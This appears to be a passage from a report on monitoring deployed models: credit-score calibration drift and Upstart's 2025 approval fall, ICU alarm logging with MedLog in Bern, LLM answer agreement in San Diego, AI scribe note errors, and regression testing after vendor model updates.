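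The choice of label matters a lot in the LendingClub data. Amed and colleagues used loans made between July 2015 and December 2018 and counted a loan as bad only if the borrower fell 90 days behind within 12 months. In their training data, 18.6% of loans were bad, compared with 11.8% of the later loans they used to test the models in simulated use. In Solozobov's yearly figures, the default rate rose over much the same period. The samples differ, so this doesn't show which trend is right, but a lender that relied on either one alone could adjust its default probabilities in the wrong direction.

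When outcomes arrive steadily, a lender can use a control chart that adds up evidence of poor calibration over time. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) tested such charts on an image classifier. Some charts detected the loss of calibration, but those set to look for a change in the opposite direction did not. A lender worried about losses would look for more defaults than predicted, and would need a second chart to detect fewer defaults than predicted, which would show that it had become too cautious.

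### Rival models

Another common practice is to test the model in use, called the champion, against one or more rival models, called challengers. Amed and colleagues simulated this on three sets of loans. At each update, they trained challengers on the newest loans with known outcomes, compared them with the champion on a later group of loans, and put the winner into use.

After 12 monthly updates on LendingClub data, the updated model had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.679 for one left unchanged. The 30% of borrowers it ranked riskiest included 55.4% of all defaulters, compared with 53.2% for the unchanged model. On US small business loans, the AUROC was 0.948 after 12 quarterly updates and 0.889 without them. The contest compared models mainly by AUROC, so a challenger with better probabilities but the same ranking would have had no advantage. The newest challenger still depended on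 outcomes that took up to a year to arrive.

Some lenders let a challenger decide a share of live applications. If it approves people whom the champion would have declined, the lender sees some outcomes that it would otherwise miss because of selective labels. The lender can also compare the two models' scores immediately, without waiting for outcomes. Growing disagreement may be a sign of drift, but Solozobov notes that disagreement won't grow if both models deteriorate in the same way. This is likely if both learned from the same old loans.

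Picking the better model before outcomes arrive is hard. *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk* (Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Brazil's central bank, tested ways to predict whether a model trained on one bank's loans or one trained on the whole financial system's would do better on later loans. Choosing the model that fitted past data better was right in 26 of 48 comparisons, little better than chance. The best method, which simulated defaults from the average of the two models' predictions, was right in 34. That would be a meaningful improvement if it held up, but the comparisons covered only six banks over eight months and were not independent of each other.

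### Performance estimated from the model's own confidence

A lender can also estimate its model's performance by treating the predicted probabilities as correct, a method called confidence-based performance estimation. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default each and another 1,000 a 20% risk each, the lender would expect 50 + 200 = 250 defaults. The lender can estimate measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value in the same way, by counting a borrower with a 20% risk as one fifth of a default.

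This works well for pure input drift. If the next 2,000 borrowers include 500 with a 5% probability of default and 1,500 with a 20% probability, the method predicts 325 defaults, which is right if those probabilities still hold. The lender learns that losses will rise before anyone defaults.

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses the method to evaluate such a classifier, gives the method's two main assumptions as calibrated probabilities and no concept drift. The 2016 LendingClub loans would have violated the first assumption. If the original 2,000 borrowers' log-odds of default rose by 0.50, their real risks would be about 8% and 29%, and around 370 would default. The method's estimate would still be 250, because neither the inputs nor the model's outputs would have changed.

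Solozobov (2026) writes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a companion study on fraud, that the method typically overestimates performance once calibration has broken. For a lender, the direction of the error depends on the decision. When the lender approves a borrower with a predicted default risk of 10%, the method estimates a 90% chance of repayment, but the actual chance is now 85%. When the lender refuses an applicant with a predicted risk of 30%, the method estimates a 30% chance that the applicant would have defaulted, but the actual chance is now 41%. The method therefore makes approvals look better than they are and refusals look worse, and the lender loses money on the approvals.

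Recalibrating on old loans before using the method would not help, because those loans have the old default rate. The lender needs recent outcomes to check whether the probabilities are still accurate, and the first outcomes available for new loans are early missed payments.

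## Upstart's credit model and its fall in approvals in 2025

Upstart, an American lending platform, regularly recalibrates its credit model to recent repayments rather than waiting for analysts to notice early missed payments and correct it. In the summer of 2025 this led the company to approve fewer people and charge others more, and the share of loan requests that ended in a loan fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Investors learned of the fall in November, when the chief executive said the model had perhaps overreacted. The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that some tightening was reasonable and that Upstart tightened too much.

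### How the model follows the economy

Upstart connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, and earns most of its revenue from fees. Upstart (2025) reports that 91% of the loans made in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated, with no work by its staff. The figure excludes requests that failed. Because so few people looked at individual cases, Upstart was unlikely to get early complaints like those from Michigan's nurses.

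Upstart launched Model 22, a new version of its credit model, in early May 2025. Anthony Dunn's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) quotes Upstart's technology chief, Paul Gu, as saying that earlier versions used neural networks only in their base layer, while Model 22 used them at every level. Gu said this made the model better at separating good borrowers from bad ones, measured against a textbook credit model that Upstart uses as its benchmark. The chief executive, Dave Girouard, said Model 22 was the main reason conversion rose from 19% in the first quarter to 24% in the second.

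Ranking borrowers is only part of the task. Upstart also adjusts the overall level of predicted risk to the state of the economy, and it publishes a simplified version of that adjustment as the Upstart Macro Index. A value of 1.25 means that the economy is making defaults 25% more common than their long-run average. Upstart (2026) describes the calculation roughly as follows:

1. A model predicts, for each month of a loan, whether the borrower will be up to date, late or in default.
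2. The calendar date is one of the model's inputs, alongside thousands of facts about the borrower and the loan.
3. Analysts compare the model's predictions for different dates and attribute the difference in default risk to the economy.

Because the model uses late payments, Upstart doesn't have to wait the three to five months that usually pass between a first late payment and a default. But the index treats anything the recorded facts can't explain as an effect of the economy, so it would rise even in an unchanged economy if borrowers became riskier in a way that Upstart doesn't record.

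Suppose a bank accepts loans with a predicted default risk of up to 20%. If an applicant would have a 13% risk in a normal economy, the predicted risk is 18.2% when the index is 1.4, and the bank approves the loan. At 1.6 the predicted risk is 20.8%, and the bank refuses it. An applicant with a normal risk of 5% gets a loan either way, but the predicted risk rises from 7% to 8%. In the earlier example of one-year loans, that increase would raise the break-even interest rate from 4.5% to 5.2%.

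This adjustment continually corrects for concept drift, but it makes the model's outputs harder to monitor. When the index rises from 1.4 to 1.6, every predicted risk in the example rises by a seventh, even though the applicants are the same. An alarm on the average score would go off whether or not the correction was right.

### What changed between the second and third quarters

The table compares the two quarters. Upstart published the third-quarter loan figures and both conversion rates. The other figures are calculated from these and Upstart's reported growth rates.

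| | April to June 2025 | July to September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan requests | 1.56 million | 2.08 million | +33% |
| Loans made | 372,000 | 428,000 | +15% |
| Conversion | 23.9% | 20.6% | −3.3 points |
| Average loan | $7,580 | $6,670 | −12% |
| Total lent | $2.82 billion | $2.85 billion | +1% |

At the second quarter's conversion rate, the third quarter's requests would have produced about 497,000 loans, 69,000 more than Upstart made. A small part of the fall in the rate occurred because Upstart began counting requests for home loans in the third quarter. Upstart says that including them earlier would have lowered the previous rates by less than half a percentage point. Calculated the same way for both quarters, the rate fell by between 2.8 and 3.3 percentage points, and it was still well above the 16.3% of a year earlier.

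Conversion is the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate. It depends on how many applicants the lender approves and how many of those take the loan. If a lender approves 30 out of 100 applicants and 24 accept, conversion is 24%. It falls to 21% if the lender approves only 26 and 21 accept, or if it still approves 30 but only 21 accept. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) describes conversion as a reflection of the number of loans approved, which leaves out how many approved applicants take the loan.

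Upstart's published results for the quarter don't include an approval rate, so the claim that approvals fell is based on its managers' statements. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Gu attributes the change mainly to approvals, and notes that a refused applicant cannot convert. Girouard adds that the company still approved the borrowers with the best credit but raised their rates slightly, which made them less likely to accept.

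### Four explanations and the data that could separate them

The fall in approvals could have been a correct response to higher risk, an overreaction, a result of different people applying, a loss of good borrowers to cheaper lenders, or all of these at once.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | When the data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | Defaults on loans made just before the tightening, compared with the risk predicted for them | After months of payments |
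| Overreaction | Repayment by applicants near the cut-off, including some whom Upstart refused | After months, and only if somebody lent to them |
| Different applicants | The third quarter's applications, rescored with June's calibration | The same day |
| Competition | Acceptance by approved applicants, by credit band and by the gap to rivals' rates | Within weeks |

Outside estimates provide some evidence of higher risk. TheFly's *Upstart’s August average 30+ day delinquencies figure corrected at BTIG* reports estimates by an analyst at BTIG, an investment firm. The share of Upstart loans at least 30 days late rose from 5.4% in June to 6.1% in July and 6.2% in August. The usual range since late 2022 had been 6% to 8%, so the increase mostly brought an unusually low figure back to normal. The analyst had first mistakenly put the August figure above 11.2%, which would have made the tightening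 look far too mild.

Upstart's finance chief, Sanjay Datta, gave another reason for caution. Borrowers were repaying early, so each loan earned less interest to cover defaults, and the model raised rates to make up for it. This would be a correct response to the lost interest even if no borrower had become more likely to default. Datta also thought that faster repayment was a good sign for defaults in the longer run.

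A change in who applied could account for the whole fall. Requests rose by about 520,000 between the two quarters, and loans by 56,000. If the original 1.56 million requests had kept converting at 23.9%, the additional requests would have needed to convert at only 11% to reach the third quarter's total. A rate that low is possible for people whom a marketing campaign had just persuaded to apply. Gu acknowledged that the company had marketed to some people who were less likely to be approved, but presented this mostly as a consequence of the stricter model. Upstart could check by running the new applications through June's version of the model. If that version would have approved as large a share as it had in June, the applicants were not the cause.

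Girouard told analysts that the model's caution was the only factor, though Datta had said earlier in the same call that price competition played some part among borrowers with credit scores above 720. The two effects are hard to separate for those borrowers, because Upstart loses more of them after a small rise in its rate if rivals charge less.

### Fast reactions and false signals

Girouard said on the call that the model was "maybe overreacting", and that this was better than reacting too little. Gu attributed part of the tightening to real volatility in the economy, and part to the model's design and to sampling variance, the chance differences between Upstart's borrowers and the wider population.

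A rough calculation suggests that chance alone can hardly explain the index's rise during the quarter. Upstart was expecting about 105,000 repayments a day, or 3.2 million a month. If 1% of these borrowers fell behind each month, independently of one another, chance would typically move the total of 32,000 by only 0.6%. Datta put the index's rise at almost 0.2 points, and a rise from 1.4 to 1.6 implies 14% more defaults.

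Chance is a better explanation for errors in small groups. Gu said Upstart wants its models to respond separately when a particular group, such as federal employees or service workers, runs into trouble. In a group with 1% of the borrowers, about 320 would fall behind each month, and chance would typically move that number by nearly 6%. A model that treated each such movement as a real change in risk would tighten credit for some groups and loosen it for others every month without good reason.

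The obvious remedy is to average over time, which slows the response. Suppose each month's estimate gives a weight w to the newest reading and 1 − w to the previous estimate. If the errors in the readings are independent from month to month, then:

typical error of the estimate = typical error of one reading × √(w / (2 − w))

A weight of 0.4 halves the error. But if the true index then rises by 0.2 and stays there, the estimate rises by only 0.08 in the first month and by a total of 0.157 by the third. Until the estimate catches up, the lender prices its loans too low.

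Gu said that Upstart had found ways to cut its measurement error by about half, and that unwanted monthly swings in conversion should shrink by a similar amount. The company didn't explain them. It may have found a way to remove error without slowing the model, but simple averaging could have produced the same improvement while delaying warnings.

Upstart had reasons to respond quickly to changes in default risk. Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) puts the index at around 0.8 in 2021 and in the 1.4s for most of 2025. A loan with a 10% default risk in 2021's conditions would have had a risk of about 17.5% in 2025's. A lender slow to notice such a change would have lost far more than the fees Upstart missed by approving fewer loans for one quarter.

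### The doubts of analysts and investors

Upstart officially maintained that the system had worked as designed. Girouard called the caution "a feature, not a bug" and said that Upstart does not overrule its model. Gu, however, said the company had been "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative early in the quarter. If staff chose the stricter setting, part of what the executives described as the model's reaction was a management decision, and reviewers who examined only the model would not find the cause.

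Upstart reported $2.9 billion in new loans, while analysts had expected $3.3 billion. John Hecht of Jefferies, an investment bank, found the company's explanation confusing and at odds with the overall market, according to American Banker. David Scharf of Citizens Bank wrote that such misreadings raised the question of how different Upstart's model really was from those of other lenders using machine learning. Their doubts have some merit, because a general worsening of credit should have made rivals cautious too. On the call, a JPMorgan analyst noted that LendingClub and SoFi, two competitors, had strong quarters. But rivals may have reacted more slowly, and growth in lending doesn't prove that the loans were good.

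Upstart's shares opened 14.8% lower the next day and closed 9.7% lower. In April 2026 Dunn, an investor, sued the company and four executives in a federal court in California on behalf of people who had bought its securities between 14 May and 4 November 2025. The complaint alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic news, that the executives overstated its accuracy, and that they concealed the effect on revenue.

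The allegation about timing seems the strongest. On 5 August, more than a third of the way through the third quarter, Upstart raised its revenue forecast for the year from $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion. In November it cut the forecast to $1.035 billion and said that the model had been more conservative in the earlier part of the third quarter. The complaint also cites Girouard's sale of shares worth more than $13.5 million during the period. None of this establishes what the executives knew on 5 August.

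The claim that the model overreacted "frequently" has less support, since the complaint describes only one episode. The complaint also inserts "Model 22" in brackets into Girouard's remark that the system was behaving as designed. The executives were mostly describing the adjustment to the economy, which Upstart had been developing for years. Gu said the model's ability to rank borrowers was at its highest ever. The court would have to decide whether Upstart misled investors, which it could do without establishing the right number of approvals.

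The case is before Judge James Donato, according to Law360's *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2026). Investors had until 8 June 2026 to apply to be lead plaintiff. As of early December, no ruling, settlement or dismissal is known. The case is at least the second securities suit over Upstart's risk algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026).

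### Whether the tightening was justified

The index had already fallen back by the November call. Gu said on the call that, with hindsight, one could call the episode a bit of a "false negative", meaning that the model had turned away people who would have repaid. Girouard rejected that interpretation and said the caution might still prove useful.

A later change to the index favours Gu's reading. When a lender wrote off part of a loan, the index used to record the loss when the case was resolved. In February, Upstart (2026) moved these losses to when the borrower first fell behind, and revised past data to match. The revised index generally declined over the previous nine months, which included the summer of 2025. It could still have risen temporarily in July and August, but the revision weakens the case that risk was really climbing.

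Outsiders used to have difficulty checking which estimate the model had used at a given time, because Upstart revised the entire published series every week. A few months after August 2025, the published figure for that month could differ from the one used in August's decisions. Since July, Upstart (2026) has left each reading unchanged once published, except to correct errors or make major upgrades. A hospital or lender that reviews its own model needs the same kind of stable record.

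In February 2026 Gu reported that the last 12 quarterly groups of loans were returning an average of 6.08 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, and that each group was at least 2.7 points ahead. This is good evidence that Upstart had not been lending recklessly. It does little to show that the tightening was right, because a lender that refuses too many people should also earn good returns on the borrowers it accepts. The newest loans were only months old, so their returns must have depended partly on forecasts.

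A more direct test would compare defaults on the loans made between July and September 2025, which are now at least 14 months old, with the defaults that Upstart predicted when it made them. If Upstart priced the loans for an index of 1.6 and the economy turned out to match 1.4, defaults should be about one eighth lower than predicted. A ratio of actual to predicted defaults close to one would support Girouard. This test covers only people who received a loan, though, and excessive caution mainly harms those who didn't.

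The index rose again in 2026. It reached 1.5 at the end of June, and the company said this was part of the reason lending slowed in July, according to MarketBeat's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.03 EPS* (2026). In November, with the index at 1.53, Upstart (2026) lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion and cited pressure from the economy. The renewed rise suggests that borrowers' finances were still fragile, but it can't show whether the risk in August 2025 was as high as the model estimated at the time.

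### Conversion as a warning sign

A lender knows within days its conversion rate, the share of people asking for a loan who take one, while defaults on those loans may take a year or more to appear. Too much caution also immediately reduces Upstart's fee revenue, which makes the problem hard to overlook. In the third quarter of 2025, that revenue was about 6% below the company's own expectations.

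When a model becomes too lenient, conversion rises and revenue grows, so the lender gets no such warning from this figure. The losses appear later, largely in the accounts of the banks and investors that funded the loans. Upstart presented the jump in conversion from 19% to 24% after the launch of Model 22 as a success. It may well have been one, but a model that had started to underestimate risk would have produced the same jump. A lender that investigates only falls in conversion will miss excessive leniency, which is the more expensive error.

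Conversion also can't show that caution was wrong, because refused applicants leave no repayment record with the lender. This is the selective labels problem described earlier. Upstart has since partly addressed it with a newer model, M25, which also learns from loans that past applicants took from other lenders. Gu said that M25 and another new model, M24, together improved accuracy by about one percentage point on loans Upstart had already observed, and by more than 100 times as much on loans it had not won. If so, the earlier models, presumably including Model 22, were much weaker on people outside Upstart's customer base than on its own customers. The method still can't cover anyone every lender refused, and a loan with a different rate or size is an imperfect substitute for the one Upstart would have made.

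Upstart has published its lending volume every month since early 2026, but in August Gu said the company was retiring the conversion rate because it depends too much on the mix of applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). That leaves outsiders with one less measure to check. The arithmetic for 2025 supports Gu's criticism, but volume would have been a worse warning sign in the summer of 2025, because the number of loans rose by 15% and the total lent rose slightly.

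A lender can remove the effect of changes in the applicant mix by storing a fixed set of past applications and rescoring it after every recalibration. If the share that the model would approve drops from 30% to 26%, a change in applicants can't be the reason, because the applications are the same. The lender would see the drop on the day of the change, before the recalibrated model refused any new applicants.

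## What complete logs revealed: intensive care alarms in Bern and a language model in San Diego

Noori and colleagues propose a standard called MedLog for recording a medical model's inputs and outputs. The version with pilots at four sites dates from June 2026 (Zitnik Lab, *MedLog*, 2026). In an intensive care unit in Bern, researchers used the records to confirm a problem doctors had complained about, and found another that nobody at the bedside had noticed.

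### What a MedLog record contains

MedLog is inspired by syslog, a common format in which computers record events such as logins and crashes. Each MedLog record covers one use of a model and has nine fields.

| Field | Contents | When the software adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and a unique event number | At the start |
| Model | Name and version | At the start |
| User | The person or program that called the model | At the start |
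| Target | The patient or claim that the output concerns | At the start |
| Inputs | The data or prompt, or pointers to them | At the start |
| Internal artifacts | Optional workings, such as retrieved documents or uncertainty estimates | During or after the run |
| Outputs | The score, alert or text meant for staff or patients | After the run |
| Outcomes | What happened next, such as a treatment or diagnosis | Up to years later |
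| Feedback | Ratings or comments from staff | Whenever staff give them |

The software opens the record before the model produces any output, so even a failed run is recorded. Later messages carry the same event number, so the system can attach a diagnosis to a prediction made weeks before. But a doctor may order a treatment soon after an alert for unrelated reasons, so Noori and colleagues suggest also recording how strong the evidence is for each link between a prediction and a later event.

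Logs need separate fields for patient outcomes and staff feedback because staff can be wrong too. A pilot in Ho Chi Minh City logged a model that predicts when tetanus will get worse. For one patient, a clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. A hospital that treated every dismissal as a false alarm would have recorded those five as model errors.

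### Alarms in the first hour

The Bern model, BEACON, estimates every five minutes whether a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. It combines many small decision trees and uses data such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Its developers trained it on more than 55,000 patients admitted between 2008 and 2019. The hospital ran it silently for a short time, then began showing its alarms to doctors in a randomised trial. The MedLog pilot covered 212 admissions over 114 days and produced 223,840 records.

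Doctors soon reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The records confirmed this, with 16.5% of all alarms falling in the first hour of a stay. At one record every five minutes, the pilot covered about 18,650 patient-hours, so the first hours of the 212 stays made up about 1.1% of the time. Alarms were therefore roughly 15 times as frequent in the first hour as over the whole pilot.

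These early alarms were also of little use. Noori and colleagues report that patients who later developed organ failure had about the same alarm rate in the first hour as those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped notifying doctors of alarms during that hour, when they are usually watching the patient closely anyway.

Michigan's nurses had made a similar complaint, and their hospital switched off every sepsis alert. Bern could be more selective because it knew when the alarms occurred. But after each alarm, BEACON stays quiet for a set period, which gets longer for patients who remain at high risk. If an alarm that no doctor sees also starts this quiet period, Bern's policy could delay a later alarm that a doctor might need.

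### A low risk score based on an old blood test

The second problem involved lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation fails. The researchers looked at records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed and grouped them by the age of the last lactate result. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old, even though all these patients were about to deteriorate.

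The likely reason is that the model had learned from doctors' habits. Doctors test lactate often when they are worried and rarely when a patient seems well. Suppose that in the training records, 180 of 1,000 patients with a fresh result deteriorated, compared with 10 of 1,000 who had gone 22 hours without a test. A model that predicts 18% for the first group and 1% for the second is right on average, but it badly underestimates the risk for the ten patients whose decline the doctors had not suspected.

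An early warning system is most useful for those patients. Michigan's first sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as an input, had a similar weakness.

A good model would also produce some of the fall from 0.18 to 0.01, because patients with old results are at lower risk on average. The figures also come from only 72 patients, and probably far fewer had results more than 22 hours old. But a risk of 0.01 is very unlikely to set off an alarm, and a doctor who watches the score fall overnight may take it as a sign of recovery when the model has just received no new blood test result.

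BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem. They altered their test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect. However, they had labelled any moment with a missing lactate or blood pressure value as "ambiguous" and left it out of training and testing. This removed many of the cases in which old results matter most.

The other checks described so far would probably also have missed the problem. Doctors were testing as usual, so input monitoring like Clalit's would have found no shift. An average score or an overall AUROC would have mixed these patients with thousands of routine records. Bedside staff had no alarm to complain about. To find the error, the researchers needed each prediction, the age of the data behind it and the patient's outcome in one record.

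Even with complete logs, a patient who deteriorated without another lactate test might never count as a missed case, because BEACON's definition of circulatory failure requires a lactate level above 2 mmol/L. As a simple precaution, the system could show the age of the last result beside the score, and replace the score with a request for a new test once the result is too old.

### How alarms can change the model's own data

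Doctors also ordered more lactate tests after an alarm. Within four hours of a new alarm, 74% of patients had a test, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. After adjusting for the time since the last test, the researchers estimated that the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

If the alarms caused some of these tests, BEACON was changing its own inputs. A test prompted by an alarm gives the model a fresh result, which keeps the risk score from falling because of old data. A patient without an alarm may not be tested. As that patient's last result gets older, the score drops and an alarm becomes even less likely. Early differences between two similar patients could therefore grow.

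The effect could also make the alarms seem more accurate than they are. More tests would find more lactate levels above 2, so more patients would meet the definition of circulatory failure after an alarm. The same concern arose with version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. If the hospital later retrained BEACON on these records, a recent test would mean something slightly different, because doctors would have ordered some tests because of the model's alarm rather than the patient's condition.

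Noori and colleagues caution that the alarms may not have caused the extra tests. Doctors could have ordered them after noticing the same decline that triggered the alarms. The randomised trial could help settle this if BEACON also runs during the periods when doctors don't see its alarms. Researchers could then compare how many tests follow hidden and visible alarms. A difference would be good evidence that the alarms themselves change testing.

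Logs make it easy to search for differences between groups, but the search can produce false leads. In Bern, the AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. The gap reached 0.31 in one 18-day window and briefly triggered a warning, but it soon shrank, and the researchers attribute the spike to the small number of patients. A large log can support finer comparisons. In New York, a model predicted that 31.7% of evening patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments accounted for only 2,122 of 2.9 million predictions, far too few to noticeably affect an overall average.

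### Repeated answers in San Diego

The University of California San Diego's health system has used a language model since June 2025 to help report on SEP-1, a national measure of how well hospitals treat severe sepsis. Each case takes 63 steps, which staff traditionally carry out by reading the patient's chart. The software finds relevant passages in the notes and asks Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, questions about them. It collects seven answers to each question and uses the most common one.

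Over 89 days, the hospital logged 3,766 calls to the model for 48 patients. The researchers measured agreement as the share of matching pairs among the repeated answers. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so if one answer differs from the other six, which all match, 15 pairs match, or 71%.

Average agreement was 95.4%. The model was most consistent on facts written down explicitly, such as pregnancy (100%) or refusal of treatment (98.9%). It was less consistent on questions that required interpretation, such as whether the patient had severe sepsis (88.4%) or an infection (86.4%). It almost always gave the same answer about where a patient went after discharge, but when asked whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital, it contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of the patients concerned.

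Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each reply is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two replies match if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so agreement is about 95% whether the model is right 97.6% of the time or only 2.4% of the time.

Majority voting has the same limit. If each reply has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of seven is right about 97% of the time. If a confusing note lowers that chance to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single reply. For example, a doctor may have copied "possible pneumonia" from an earlier note after tests had ruled it out. The model could then report an infection in all seven replies, a confident error that voting would not catch.

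Low agreement still helps to choose which cases a person should check, and a sudden drop in agreement would give early warning without outcome labels. Measuring accuracy requires someone to read the charts independently. The university had earlier compared a system of this kind with 100 cases completed by hand, but human reviewers also disagree on such measures.

### Errors in notes drafted by AI scribes

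AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors, existing research transcripts and scripted scenarios, so no real patients were involved.

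An AI model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important. Two AI reviewers, one of them the model that had proposed the errors, were then told to reject every claim they reasonably could, and a third model settled split decisions. They upheld 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. In blind checks of samples, a physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 they saw.

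Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. Some notes contained invented patient identities or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Without these two types of error, 24.8% of the notes would have been faulty.

The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. With the same model and evidence, the reviewer upheld 9.3% of a sample of possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore can't compare one vendor's error rate with another's unless the same reviewers checked both under the same instructions.

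Human notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) reports a comparison of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers in which the human notes scored higher in all five test cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3.

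There is less evidence from live use, and much of it relies on clinicians checking their own notes. In Fox and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and reviewed 356 of them. Omissions were the most common problem, found in 18% of the reviewed notes. The true rate may be higher, because a doctor who has forgotten a detail is unlikely to notice that the note leaves it out.

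Some errors are easy to spot, such as when a Dutch-language scribe described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", or plant care. A plausible wrong dose is much more dangerous. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that answers questions about a patient's record and cites its sources. In April 2026, clinicians testing Scout on discharge summaries found that the model occasionally misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. Only reviewers who knew how doctors usually write such descriptions could see the mistake.

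Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and never calculates doses. The testers had caught the error before any faulty summary entered a patient's chart. Duke would probably have taken longer to find the error if it had relied on complaints from ordinary users.

### When a vendor changes the model

San Diego runs its own copy of Llama, so no vendor can change the model without the hospital's knowledge. Many hospitals buy access to a model that the vendor hosts and can update at any time. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) warns that these hospitals may not always know when the vendor updates the model. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three scribes. They collected some notes in June 2026 and the rest in August, and could not tell whether the software had changed in between.

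An update can improve a model overall and still make it worse on some cases. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* gave GPT-4 the same 191 questions for a British medical exam in June 2023 and December 2024. When the questions included multiple-choice options, its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%, a net gain of 11 correct answers. The study's significance test gave p = 0.027, which is consistent with 16 answers changing from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Some of those changes may have been due to randomness in the answers rather than the update.

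GPT-4 is now several generations old, but research on later updates describes the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a way to predict which answers would get worse after updates within several model families. The new model's confidence predicted this best on multiple-choice questions, but comparing the old and new versions worked better on harder mathematics and code. A hospital therefore can't assume that low confidence will identify the cases where an update has made the model's answers worse.

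A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model, as San Diego does on a rented cloud server, is protected from unexpected updates. But the hospital has to maintain the system itself, and the model keeps making the same mistakes until somebody replaces it.

### Rerunning a fixed set of checked cases

The usual safeguard is to keep a set of cases with checked answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends choosing cases that represent the main tasks and past failures. Staff rerun them whenever the model, its instructions or the documents it searches change significantly. They compare the new results with the old ones and can reject the update if it has introduced errors.

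Duke has added two such tests to Scout. In May 2026, its engineers found that if a search failed partway through, Scout could in principle write an answer without supporting evidence. They moved the evidence check to just before the final answer, and the two tests now check before each release that the fault has not returned.

A vendor can also change its service without announcing it, so hospitals need to run the tests on a schedule as well. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one model's code passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change by the provider, but chance could also explain a single failure. Running each case several times would help distinguish a change in the service from chance. If a model gets a case wrong 20% of the time, one run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem and five runs have a 67% chance.

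Small test sets often miss rare errors. If an update causes a serious mistake in one note out of 500, a set of 200 representative cases has a 67% chance of missing it. The average score can also stay the same when ten cases get better and ten get worse, so staff should examine every answer that changed.

Test sets also go out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026), a set of questions on Australian clinical policy, corrected its answer on acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 to match the current guideline. Its maintainers had kept the models' replies, so they could rescore most of them without rerunning any model. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) instead generates new questions from recent patient records, using a method that 19 clinicians have checked. But if a model scores lower on new questions, the questions may be harder. To find out, the hospital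 has to run the model's old version on them too, which is possible only if the vendor still offers it.

Hospitals that use another language model to grade the answers also have to watch for changes in the grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied five version updates to models that mark essays. All five changed how strictly the models graded, and four clearly changed how closely their marks agreed with other ratings. A hospital that updated its grader and its clinical model in the same week could not tell which update had changed the score. If it keeps the old outputs, it can grade them again with the new grader.

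A fixed test set can cover only a small part of what staff ask. Duke's users wrote 46,485 different prompts in 11 months and saved 752 for reuse. Only two of those had completed the approval process for use across the health system. The logs partly make up for this, because Duke can draw new test cases from real requests and, when it finds a fault in a saved prompt, identify the people who may have received a wrong answer.

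Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, says it tests new versions against earlier ones and then monitors clinicians' edits, ratings and comments, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Edits are useful evidence of the quality of live notes, but if clinicians make fewer after an update, the notes may have improved, or the clinicians may have started signing them without reading closely. To find out which, a hospital would have to compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations.

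## Checking a brain-bleed detector one scan at a time

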